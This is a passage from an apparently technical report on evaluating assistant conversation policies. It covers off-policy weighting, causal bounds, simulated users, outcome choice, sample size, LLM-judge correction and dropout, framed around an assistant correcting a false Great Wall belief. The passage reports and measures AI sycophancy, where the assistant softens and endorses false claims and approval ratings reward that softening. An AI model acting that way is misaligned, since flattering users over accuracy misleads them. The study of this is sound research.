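The comparison also didn't test weighting under normal conditions. The logged agents always chose their most probable tokens, so there were no real odds to record, and the researchers instead used the probabilities that the models assigned to the text of each action.

The mathematical argument for the method also has a gap. Liu and colleagues multiply the probability of a logged episode by the new agent's probabilities, and say that with a perfect world model this gives exactly the new agent's episodes. The correct formula also divides by the logging agent's probabilities. Suppose the logging agent searches 90% of the time and clicks 10%, while the new agent does each half the time. Without the division, the relative weights are 0.9 × 0.5 for searching and 0.1 × 0.5 for clicking, so searches still make up 90% of the total.

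This matters because ADWM uses the formula to steer the world model towards observations that make the new agent's later actions more likely. The correct formula involves no such steering, because a web page responds to a click the same way whatever the agent plans to do next. Removing the steering lowered the rank correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30, so steering seems to help in practice, but the theory does not explain why.

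For an assistant, the world model would have to predict a person's next message. The Great Wall logs contain only 12 users whose assistant asked a question and then held its position, so the predictions of a model trained on these logs would be mostly guesswork for such users. ADWM avoids extreme weights by relying on these predictions.

### When the log omits what the assistant knew

An assistant may know things about a user that its logs don't contain. Suppose it remembers from earlier conversations that some users teach physics, and it holds its position more often with them. These users would do better on the quiz whatever the assistant did, so a researcher who sees only the current conversation would wrongly attribute their higher scores to the assistant holding its position. The same kind of confounding arises when an assistant holds its position mostly with mild users.

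Recorded odds solve this problem even if the memory stays private. If the software gave the physics teachers a 40% chance of an assistant that holds and everyone else 10%, the researcher can weight the conversations in which the assistant held by 1/0.4 and 1/0.1 without knowing who teaches physics. Each user's weighted outcome still averages to the right value. This works only if the software recorded the odds it used for each user and gave every user some chance of each action.

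Without recorded odds, a researcher can calculate how wrong the estimate might be. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, do this for hidden factors that affect one action and what happens next, but have no direct effect later. Among people with the same history, the records show what happened to those who received an action. What would have happened to the others could be anything. The probability of a result under that action therefore lies between

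P(action and result | history) and P(action and result | history) + P(other action | history).

The method works backwards through the decisions, as Q-learning does, using the worst possible probabilities for the lower bound and the best for the upper bound. Alvarez and Ferrando prove that the bounds are sharp, meaning no narrower interval is valid without further assumptions.

In the Great Wall logs, 20% of the users who pushed back after a question met an assistant that held its position, and 60% of those were correct. If all the others would have failed under holding, the success rate would be 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If all of them would have passed, it would be 0.12 + 0.8 = 0.92. With the engaged users included, the value of ask-then-hold lies between 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.37 and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.92 = 0.85. The bounds widen if the opening may also have depended on hidden information:

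| Decisions that may depend on hidden information | Possible value of ask-then-hold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| Holding or softening | 0.37 to 0.85 |
| Both decisions, through separate temporary factors | 0.15 to 0.91 |
| Both decisions, through a lasting trait | 0.04 to 0.99 |

These ranges assume that the rates in the logs are the true rates. Alvarez and Ferrando also do not account for sampling error, which would make the ranges even wider.

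The last row is not covered by their method, which excludes lasting traits. That row uses only the 5.2% of conversations that fit the whole policy and allows any result for the rest. A memory or user profile is usually a lasting trait, since it can influence every reply. The method is better suited to temporary factors, such as a frustrated tone that a voice assistant detected on one turn but that the transcript does not record.

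Bounds can still settle a question when the differences are large. Alvarez and Ferrando reanalysed a textbook example of HIV treatment with a million imaginary patients and two treatment decisions, allowing hidden factors to affect the first decision. They found that treating patients both times would give an average immune cell count between 140 and 156, while no other fixed plan could exceed 135.

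When the bounds overlap, Alvarez and Ferrando suggest choosing the policy with the best worst case. This rule tends to favour the logging policy's usual actions, because the bounds for common actions are narrower. If hidden information may have affected only the response to pushback, correct-then-soften has a value between 0.53 and 0.61. Its worst case is higher than ask-then-hold's, which is 0.37, so a developer who followed the rule would keep the assistant's usual behaviour and never discover the better policy.

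A researcher can narrow the bounds by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden information affected the assistant's choices. Suppose it could at most double or halve the odds of holding. The true chance that a user's assistant held would then be between 1/9 and 1/3 instead of exactly 1/5, so the weight for that decision would be between 3 and 9. The weights must still average 5, and the value of ask-then-hold would be between 0.52 and 0.76. Alvarez and Ferrando point to a 2025 method by Tan that uses limits of this kind and also allows for lasting traits. A researcher can't tell from the logs whether a factor of two is realistic, but the developer may be able to find out by checking how much the assistant's behaviour changes when its memory is switched off.

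## Can simulated users stand in for people?

Recorded conversations can't show how people would respond to replies the assistant never gave, but a simulated user will respond to any reply. A researcher could therefore run the whole Great Wall trial without recruiting anyone. The results would apply to people only if simulated users react to the assistant as people do.

### A trial without participants

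Simulation removes many of the practical limits on a sequential trial. The researcher sets and records the probability of every action, so no action has to be rare. With 80,000 simulated conversations instead of 800 real ones, the standard error for ask-then-hold would fall from 0.030 to 0.003.

The researcher can also restart a conversation from a saved point and continue it in several ways, as in the audit of mental health chatbots. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes a system that does this for customer-service agents. It saves the conversation, the agent's state and the contents of its databases before each user message. A language model then picks a point where a different message might change what follows, and the system restarts the conversation from there. With 12 conversations per task, eight complete conversations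 plus four branches revealed 16.2 failures per 100,000 tokens the agent wrote, compared with 13.6 for 12 complete conversations.

That system is designed to find failures, so at each branch it writes three alternative messages and uses the one least like the original. Its failure rates therefore don't estimate how often users would encounter one. A trial would restart from the saved point but let the simulated user reply as usual.

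The small standard error measures only chance variation between runs. If simulated users react differently from people, 80,000 conversations give a precise estimate of the wrong value.

### Realistic messages and realistic reactions

A simulated user can resemble people in style, in average behaviour, or in how its behaviour changes with what the assistant does. Comparisons between adaptive policies depend on the last.

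Style is the easiest aspect of a simulated user to check, and simulators often get it wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same customer-service tasks. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote but 1% of what GPT-4o wrote when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. These differences may not matter much in themselves, since a customer can make the same objection politely or bluntly, but they can change how the assistant responds.

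A simulator can match people's average behaviour and still give wrong answers. In the Great Wall trial, 40% of users push back after a correction and 60% after a question. Half of the users get each opening, so 50% push back overall. Suppose simulator A pushes back half the time whichever opening it gets. Its average is right, but it misses the difference between the openings. Suppose simulator B is too agreeable after a correction and pushes back only 5% of the time, but responds to questions as people do.

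If the quiz results within each group stay the same, the policies have these values:

| Policy | People (40% and 60% push back) | Simulator A (50% and 50%) | Simulator B (5% and 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then hold | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Correct, then soften | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Correct, then hold | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Ask, then soften | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

With simulator A, ask-then-soften moves from last place to a tie for second. With simulator B, the best policy drops to third.

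An error of the same size after both openings would still distort the comparison. If simulated users pushed back 20 percentage points too often after each opening, ask-then-hold's lead over correct-then-soften would grow from 0.10 to 0.14, because pushback is associated with a 35-point drop in quiz results under correct-then-soften but only a 15-point drop under ask-then-hold.

The simulated quiz results may also be wrong, because a language model playing someone who believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon was probably trained on many statements that it isn't.

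Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether language models that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects correctly. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 short interventions about climate change or none. Three small language models predicted each participant's answers from a personal profile. Their predictions were off by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, almost as accurate as regressions fitted to the human data, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

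Making individual simulated answers more realistic often made the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added the answers of six similar participants to the prompt, individual predictions improved for all three models, but the error in the estimated effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Across countries, the correlation between individual prediction error and effect error was only 0.10. The true correlation may be higher, because each country had only about 80 people per condition, which made the effects measured in people uncertain.

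Simulated participants were also too consistent. People's belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with the effort they put into a task that funded tree planting, but for one model's simulated participants the correlation was 0.39. A simulated user who says "oh, I see" might be too likely to pass the later quiz, which would make polite agreement look like learning.

### One persona, two people

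Researchers usually specify only a few facts about the person a simulated user plays, such as age and sex. The language model fills in the rest using the whole conversation. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that this can turn the same persona into different people in the two arms of a trial. For example, a simulated "30-year-old man" may become a serious athlete if a health coach discusses exercise in technical terms, but someone who rarely exercises if the coach speaks more generally.

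Let L be the stated persona, X the traits it leaves out and a the assistant's action. In a randomized trial with people, the average outcome under action a is

E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | L).

The mix of unstated traits, P(x | L), is the same whatever the assistant does, because people bring these traits to the conversation. With simulated users, the average is

E[Y | a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] × P(x | a, L).

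The mix of traits among the simulated users then depends on the assistant's action. Lin and colleagues call this user drift and attribute it to training on text in which different kinds of people end up in different situations.

Suppose again that 60% of mild users and 20% of firm users end up with the correct belief, whatever the assistant does. Half of real users are mild, but the persona doesn't specify whether the user is mild or firm. If a gentle question leads the language model to write a mild user 70% of the time, 48% of simulated users will be correct (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%). If a blunt correction leads it to write a firm user 70% of the time, only 32% will be correct. The simulated trial then shows a 16-point advantage for the gentle question when there is none.

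Lin and colleagues describe a simulated experiment as an observational study, but the assignment is random. The 16 points therefore correctly measure how the opening changes what the simulator writes, though not how it would change a person whose traits were already fixed. Restarting from a saved conversation doesn't solve this, because any trait the transcript doesn't establish can still differ between the two branches.

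To detect drift, Lin and colleagues use negative control outcomes, which are answers that the assistant's action should not be able to affect. In the Great Wall trial, the researcher could ask simulated users after the conversation whether they had studied physics at school. The difference between the arms is the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | a = 1, L) − P(z | a = 0, L)|,

where z runs over the possible answers. If 50% say yes in one arm and 30% in the other, the TVD is 0.20.

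Even without drift, the TVD averages about 0.10 by chance when each arm has 30 conversations and half of the simulated users answer yes to the question. The researcher can estimate this baseline by shuffling the arm labels and recalculating the TVD.

Lin and colleagues tested six simulators in two settings. In one, simulated users read a statement saying that border security should be a high or a low priority, then answered a survey question about illegal immigration. In the other, they discussed a book or film for several turns with an assistant instructed to praise or criticize it, then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The negative controls included questions about race, citizenship and political party, and for most simulators the answers differed noticeably between the arms.

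Two of the weaker simulators, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed very little drift in the film test, perhaps because they inferred less from the conversation. But they were also the worst at recalling their stated traits after a discussion about books, so low drift doesn't make a simulator faithful.

A control question must also be one that the assistant can't affect. Some of the survey's controls were about other political priorities, such as terrorism. A statement about border security might change how real people answer a question about terrorism, so a difference in the answers isn't necessarily drift.

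### Writing more into the persona

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose fixing more traits in advance. After the conversation, the researcher asks the simulated users in both arms about a trait, picks one answer at random from the combined set, and adds it to the persona for both arms. The researcher then restarts the experiment with the longer persona and repeats the process until the TVD is small enough. Drawing from both arms avoids giving everyone the traits that one action suggests.

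In the survey, drift eventually fell, but for several simulators it first rose as the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, then fell after they added religion and questions about the topic itself, such as whether the person worried about crime. In the conversations about books and films, drift fell for many simulators but hardly changed for others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects usually shifted during the early rounds and then settled.

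A stable estimate could still be wrong. Lin and colleagues had no human trial for comparison, so their results don't show whether the adjustment brought the effects closer to those in people. The added traits also come from the simulator, and they can make the arms more alike while making the simulated population as a whole less like the real one.

For the Great Wall trial, it would be better to take the simulated users' traits from real people. The researcher could ask a sample of users how sure they are of the claim, where they learned it and how often they change their minds, then give each simulated user one person's answers.

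### Do simulated users push back at the right moments?

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, directly compared simulated users' reactions with those of real users. Huang took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Given the same history, simulators wrote the user's next message. A judge model then labelled the real and simulated messages for pushback.

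| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

People pushed back 12 percentage points more often after a challenge, but users simulated by GPT-6 Luna showed no such increase. The 95% interval for the difference between the human and simulated increases is 8 to 17 points. GPT-6.1 Sol and the two larger Claude models came closer to the human increase, although they pushed back much more often than people did overall. The Claude results come from only 200 conversations.

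GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant challenged the user and another model judged the challenge correct, GPT-6 Luna pushed back 21% of the time, about as often as people did (19%). When the assistant endorsed a position that the judge considered wrong, GPT-6 Luna pushed back 58% of the time, compared with 12% for people. In these cases, it often disputed the belief it was supposed to express. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulated one explained what was wrong with it.

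This would be a serious problem in the Great Wall trial, where the user's belief is false. An assistant that holds its position correctly challenges the user, and one that fully gives way endorses a false claim. If GPT-6 Luna behaved as it did in Huang's data, it would argue more with the assistant that gives way, whereas people argue more with the one that holds its position. In a sycophancy test, such a simulator would mostly apply pressure after the assistant had made a mistake.

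The size of the gap depends on what counts as pushback. In 21% of its messages after a challenge, GPT-6 Luna wrote something like "I meant ...", as if the assistant had misunderstood. In about half of a small sample of these messages, it was actually insisting on the original request. Counting such messages as pushback would reduce the gap from 12 points to between 5 and 8.

Huang's study also did not randomize whether the assistant challenged or endorsed a user, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. The main comparison leaves out people who stopped replying, and people stopped slightly more often after a challenge. Language models did all the labelling. One alternative judge found almost no gap in 100 conversations, though it agreed less well with the main judge on the real messages.

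Huang tried to improve GPT-6 Luna in two ways. Showing it real replies to similar challenges or endorsements brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's but didn't make it react to the assistant's stance. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored a difference in pushback between challenges and endorsements of about the right size. With these instructions, it corrected its own false beliefs less often, but it still disputed about half of the challenges that the judge considered wrong.

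### Rankings and absolute rates

The best evidence for simulation comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries talked with four versions of an assistant without knowing which was which. Two versions had extra training on people's preferences, one had no extra training, and one received information about the user in its instructions. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's profile, and talked with the same four versions.

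The simulated users ranked the versions in the same order as people did, and the two groups' estimated strengths of preference had a correlation of 0.98. This is encouraging, but with only four versions, the correlation could be high mainly because the simulated users recognized the weakest one. When GPT-4o read the people's conversations instead of holding new ones, the correlation was 0.99, but GPT-4o's ranking swapped the top two versions.

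Predictions for individuals were much worse. Simulated users who held their own conversations picked the real person's favourite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They also chose the assistant in the first position 45% of the time and the one in the last position only 7%. Kirk and colleagues had randomized the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking.

When a person's message was more flattering or agreeable than usual, the assistant's next reply tended to be more sycophantic, but with simulated users it tended to be less sycophantic. This may be because the simulated users were far more agreeable than people from early on. The messages weren't randomized, so these correlations between turns don't establish cause, but they suggest that a test with simulated users could miss a form of sycophancy that builds up with real users.

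Absolute success rates measured with simulated users are less reliable than rankings. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. More capable models were not consistently better at imitating people. A prompt describing the known differences between simulators and people made GPT-5 mini more humanlike in some ways, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

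In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used retail tasks from the same benchmark. Changing only the simulator moved one agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. They then gave people 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were set by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. The simulated average was 50% by design, and the agent succeeded 45% of the time with participants in the United States. The overall rates differed by only 5 points, but the average gap within a difficulty level was 15 points.

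With people, the agent completed 31% of the tasks on which it had always failed in simulation. Part of this difference may come from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. An agent with a 30% chance of success will fail five times in a row 17% of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than the simulated results suggested. The sorting does not as easily explain why the agent completed only 39% of tasks with people when its success rate on them in simulation was 60%.

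The simulated results also matched some groups better than others. The average gap was 12 points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, 39% of the time compared with 51% for the first.

Both studies tested people with only one agent, so they show that simulated success rates can be wrong but not that simulators would rank two agents wrongly. Pulipaka and colleagues used three simulators to compare three assistants, but did not test the assistants with people. Each cell below lists the figures for the default simulator, then Gemma-4-26B, then GPT-6 Astra.

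| Assistant | Sycophancy failures | Failures to acknowledge or respect the user |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42%, 38%, 42% | 17%, 25%, 42% |
| GLM 5.3 | 57%, 62%, 64% | 10%, 12%, 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67%, 70%, 72% | 40%, 54%, 63% |

Sycophancy rates hardly depended on the simulator. With the prompt that puts accuracy first, Pulipaka and colleagues found that failure rates on the other scale were 21 to 25 points higher with the strongest simulator than with the weakest. As the simulated user, GPT-6 Astra repeated the user's feelings over several turns and pressed for verdicts on other people, which made a detached reply a clearer failure. The ranking of the assistants did not change with the simulator on either scale.

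This agreement shows that the ranking didn't depend on one simulator, but people might still produce a different ranking. All three simulators followed the same plan for each scenario, so they could make the same mistakes.

### Correcting the simulation with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and level of difficulty. Li and Ji similarly recommend using simulated effects to choose what to test with people. A developer could simulate dozens of policies, drop the clearly bad ones and randomize people among the rest.

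The human results can then correct the simulated ones. Li and Ji mention prediction-powered inference, a method that combines many predictions with a smaller number of real outcomes. For one policy, a simple version is

corrected value = average simulated result for all profiles + average of (real result − simulated result) for the people who followed the policy.

The profiles describe people in the target population before they talk with the assistant. Each person in the trial also has a simulated twin with the same profile. Suppose correct-then-soften has a value of 0.68 in simulator B, but people whose conversations follow that policy score 0.12 lower on average than their twins. The corrected value is then 0.56. In a SMART, the average difference between people and their twins is calculated with the usual inverse probability weights.

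This correction assumes that the people in the trial are a random sample of the population the profiles describe, that the researcher knows the probability of every assignment, and that outcomes are not missing for reasons related to the results. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate, but the researcher must choose it and its prompt before seeing the outcomes, or choose them using data from different people. Otherwise, the simulated twins may match these participants better than they would match anyone else.

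The gain in precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals. If simulated and real results have a correlation of r, the variance falls by at most a proportion of r², even with unlimited simulation and the best scaling of the predictions. The maximum reduction is 25% for a correlation of 0.5, but only 4% for a correlation of 0.2. A simulator that gets the population average right but makes the same prediction for everyone does not improve precision. The weak individual predictions in *PRISM-X* suggest that the gain may often be small.

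Restarting simulated conversations could help with Murphy's estimator for sequential trials, which requires an updated prediction after the user reacts to the opening. A researcher could get this prediction by giving the simulator the person's real conversation up to that point and simulating the rest many times. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o picked a person's favourite assistant 40% of the time after reading that person's real conversations, compared with 32% after holding its own conversations.

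A developer might also want to use the correction for policies that no one in the trial followed. This requires the much stronger assumption that the simulator makes the same error for every policy. Subtracting simulator B's error of 0.12 from its estimate for ask-then-hold would give 0.54, which is below the corrected 0.56 for correct-then-soften. The true value for ask-then-hold is 0.66. Simulator B was wrong about reactions to corrections but not about reactions to questions, so its error for one policy could not be used to correct its estimate for the other.

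A trial with people can't show whether a policy works if the developer dropped it after simulation. If only simulator B's two best policies went on to the trial, both would open with a correction, and nobody would test ask-then-hold with people. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping every policy that does well with at least one of several simulators, and by including a few that do badly with all of them. With only four policies, it would be safer to skip the screening and randomize people among all four.

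## Which outcomes and how many conversations does a sound comparison need?

Before randomizing anyone, a researcher has to decide what to measure, when to measure it and how many conversations to collect. The choice of outcome comes first because it can determine which policy ranks highest.

### Approval, accuracy and benefit

The outcome in the Great Wall trial is a quiz some days after the conversation. Suppose the researcher also counts thumbs-up ratings at the end of each chat. Of the users who engage, 80% give one. Among those who push back, the share is 70% if the assistant softens and 40% if it holds its position. The g-formula then gives these values:

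| Policy | Thumbs-up | Correct on the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, then soften | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Ask, then soften | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Correct, then hold | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Ask, then hold | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The policy that teaches users the most gets the fewest thumbs-up, so a developer who relied on ratings would reject it.

A quiz also doesn't measure the final goal, which is to improve people's lives. Knowing what is visible from the Moon rarely does that. If the false belief is about a medicine, the outcomes that matter are whether the person takes it and gets better, and someone can pass a quiz without doing either.

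*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured several outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 adults in the UK to nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and in the ninth they chatted about hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chats also contained suggestions. But well-being was slightly lower among people who had discussed a problem than in the hobby group right after the conversation, and did not clearly differ at follow-up (−0.02 on a combined scale, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

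Personal advice therefore does better if the outcome is following advice, worse if it is well-being right after the chat, and no differently if it is well-being weeks later. People who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being, but so did people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Both groups may have been readier to change their lives before the trial began. Since everyone talked with a chatbot, the trial can't show whether advice is better than no conversation.

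### An effect that faded

The timing of the measurement also matters. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied 1,297 parents whose children, as far as the parents knew, had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. The researchers randomly assigned parents to see no message, read government health materials, or talk for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which used either its default style or a shorter, more conversational one. Parents then rated how likely they were to have their child vaccinated within a year.

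The table shows each group's advantage over the parents who saw no message, in standard deviations. The results for day 15 come from an earlier version of the paper, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025).

| Group | Right after | Day 15 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health materials | 0.53 | Still higher | 0.17 |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
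| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | Still higher | No clear difference |

A researcher who measured intentions only right after the chat would have preferred the default chatbot to the conversational one. By day 15, only the conversational chatbot still had a detectable effect. This doesn't prove it was better by then, because a detectable effect can be almost the same size as an undetectable one.

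No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who saw no message. Forty-five days is a short time to arrange a vaccination, and the trial recruited fewer parents than planned, so it could have missed a small effect. Parents rated the default chatbot as more empathetic than the health materials, although it was no more effective.

The comparison group matters too. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," senior author Sharath Chandra Guntuku says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. In another trial, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, parents in China could use a chatbot for two weeks. By the end, 7.1% had gotten their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of parents who received usual care. The two results don't conflict, because the Chinese parents had the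 chatbot for much longer and the trial did not compare it with good written materials.

### The sample-size formula

Let v be the variance of a policy's estimated value multiplied by the number of conversations in the trial. To compare two policies with different openings, a researcher needs

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × (v_A + v_B) / δ²

conversations, where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is δ, z₂ is 0.84. The squared term is then 7.85.

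Wu, Wang and Wahed (2021), in *Interim Monitoring in Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials*, give a general formula for the variance. With two fair coin tosses, the second only for users who push back, it becomes

v = 2e × [s_E² + (1 − e)²d²] + 4(1 − e) × [s_P² + e²d²].

Here e is the share of users who engage, s_E² and s_P² are the variances of the outcome among users who engage and users who push back, and d is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. The 2 and the 4 are the groups' weights. For a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p).

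For ask-then-hold, e is 0.4, s_E² is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, s_P² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and d is 0.15, so v is 0.741. For correct-then-soften, v is 0.710. Detecting a difference of 0.10 therefore takes

7.85 × (0.741 + 0.710) / 0.10² ≈ 1,140 conversations.

Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 4,550 conversations, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. The trial with 800 users had only a 65% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10. An A/B test of just these two policies would need about 740 conversations.

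The researcher has to guess these success rates before the trial. For a yes-or-no outcome in this design, v is at most 1, so about 1,570 conversations are enough to detect a difference of 0.10, whatever the rates are.

Trials that measure later outcomes usually need more people because effects fade. In the HPV trial, the effect of the health materials fell from 0.53 to 0.17 standard deviations. By the same formula, detecting the smaller effect takes almost ten times as many people.

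### Conversations that share a scenario

The formula assumes independent conversations. But researchers who use simulated users often run each scenario several times, and the results tend to be alike because some false beliefs are easier to correct than others. If m conversations share a scenario and their outcomes have a correlation of r, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r.

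With ten conversations per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The researcher needs about 3,190 conversations, spread over 319 scenarios, instead of 1,140. Running the same scenarios more often helps very little. With this correlation, 100 scenarios never provide more information than 500 independent conversations, however often the researcher repeats them.

This factor applies in full if every conversation on a scenario follows the same policy. If software randomizes each conversation separately, a difficult scenario lowers the results of both policies, and much of its effect cancels out of the comparison. Scenarios can still affect the comparison if one policy's advantage is larger in some than in others.

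People can form clusters too. The Chinese vaccine trial randomly assigned 180 school classes, with about 15 parents in each. This kept parents who might talk to each other in the same group. But a correlation of just 0.05 between parents in the same class would increase the required number of parents by about 70%.

### When a model does the marking

A multiple-choice quiz needs no judgement to mark. If users answer in their own words, or if the outcome is the honesty of the assistant's last reply, researchers often have a language model do the marking. Suppose this judge accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (its specificity). The share of answers it accepts is then

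0.9 × true share + 0.2 × (1 − true share) = 0.2 + 0.7 × true share.

Errors in marking raise the measured value of ask-then-hold from 0.66 to 0.662 and that of correct-then-soften from 0.56 to 0.592. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, so detecting it takes about 2,290 conversations, twice as many as with perfect marking.

Real judges can be much less strict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which judges rejected fewer than 25% of the outputs they should have rejected. With a specificity of 0.25 and the same sensitivity, the difference would shrink to 0.015.

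Judge errors that differ between arms can create a difference where none exists, while errors that are the same in every arm can only make a real difference harder to detect. For example, users whose assistant softened might write that the answer depends on whom you ask, and a lenient judge might accept this. If the judge's specificity falls to 0.6 for correct-then-soften, that policy's apparent value rises to 0.68, above that of ask-then-hold.

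To correct these errors, people can mark a random subset of the answers without knowing which policy the user met. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the subset to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then solve the equation for the true share:

true share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

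For ask-then-hold, this gives (0.662 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.66. This estimate is uncertain because the judge's error rates come from a limited number of answers marked by people. If people mark 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval about 14 points wide, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of conversations.

Prediction-powered inference can also combine model marks with human marks, just as it combines simulated results with real ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased even if the model's marks are biased. If the model marks far more answers than people do, the number of human marks needed falls by a proportion of about R², the squared correlation between model and human marks, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026).

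For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, R² is about 0.5 when 60% of answers are correct. A trial could then match the precision of 1,140 human-marked conversations by running 2,280 conversations and having people mark about 760 of them. This is worthwhile if the users are simulated, but with real users it is probably cheaper to have people mark all 1,140.

Lee and colleagues show that their correction can use one set of human marks for several arms if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this condition can fail badly. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and is 0.7 in the example. When Mistral Large marked biology questions, this measure was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's.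 Sharing the human marks in such a case can produce a confident result in the wrong direction.

The same thing happens in the Great Wall example if the judge is more lenient towards correct-then-soften. Correcting both policies with the error rates from ask-then-hold would raise the worse policy's value from 0.68 to 0.69, although its true value is 0.56. Assistants with different policies write in different styles, so human graders should mark a sample from each arm. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between kinds of output.

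### Users who leave

Trials of adaptive treatment often lose many participants. Yang, Cheng and colleagues report in *GO-SMART* that 10% had dropped out of the autism trial by week 12 and 25% by week 36.

A larger trial can make up for the lost precision. If 20% of users will probably skip the quiz, the researcher can recruit 1,425 people to end up with 1,140 results. But a larger trial doesn't remove the bias that arises when the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose that the assistant held its position after a question with 120 users, and that this annoyed 30 of them so much that they skipped the quiz, which all 30 would have got wrong. Of the other 90, 72 are correct, so losing the 30 raises the measured success rate in this group from 60% to 80% and the estimated value of ask-then-hold from 0.66 to 0.78.

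Something similar could have happened in the HPV trial. About 19% of parents in the chatbot groups did not report an intention right after the intervention, compared with 10% of those who saw no message. The parents who did not answer had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start. The researchers kept everyone in their assigned group and used multiple imputation, which fills in each missing answer many times with plausible values based on what the person had reported. This works if parents who did not answer would have given similar answers to those who did and had the same recorded characteristics, which the data can't confirm.

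Evaluators can calculate a range without such an assumption by supposing first that all the missing users would have failed and then that all would have passed. In the example, the value of ask-then-hold lies between 0.66 and 0.81. The range is narrow only if few results are missing, so it is better to prevent missing results than to correct for them afterwards. Luettgau and colleagues paid a higher hourly rate for the follow-up and kept about 95% of participants.

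A user who closes the chat window after the assistant's first reply is still in the trial. The researcher should invite them to take the quiz, because the policy led them to leave, so their result counts toward the policy's value.

### Several comparisons and early looks

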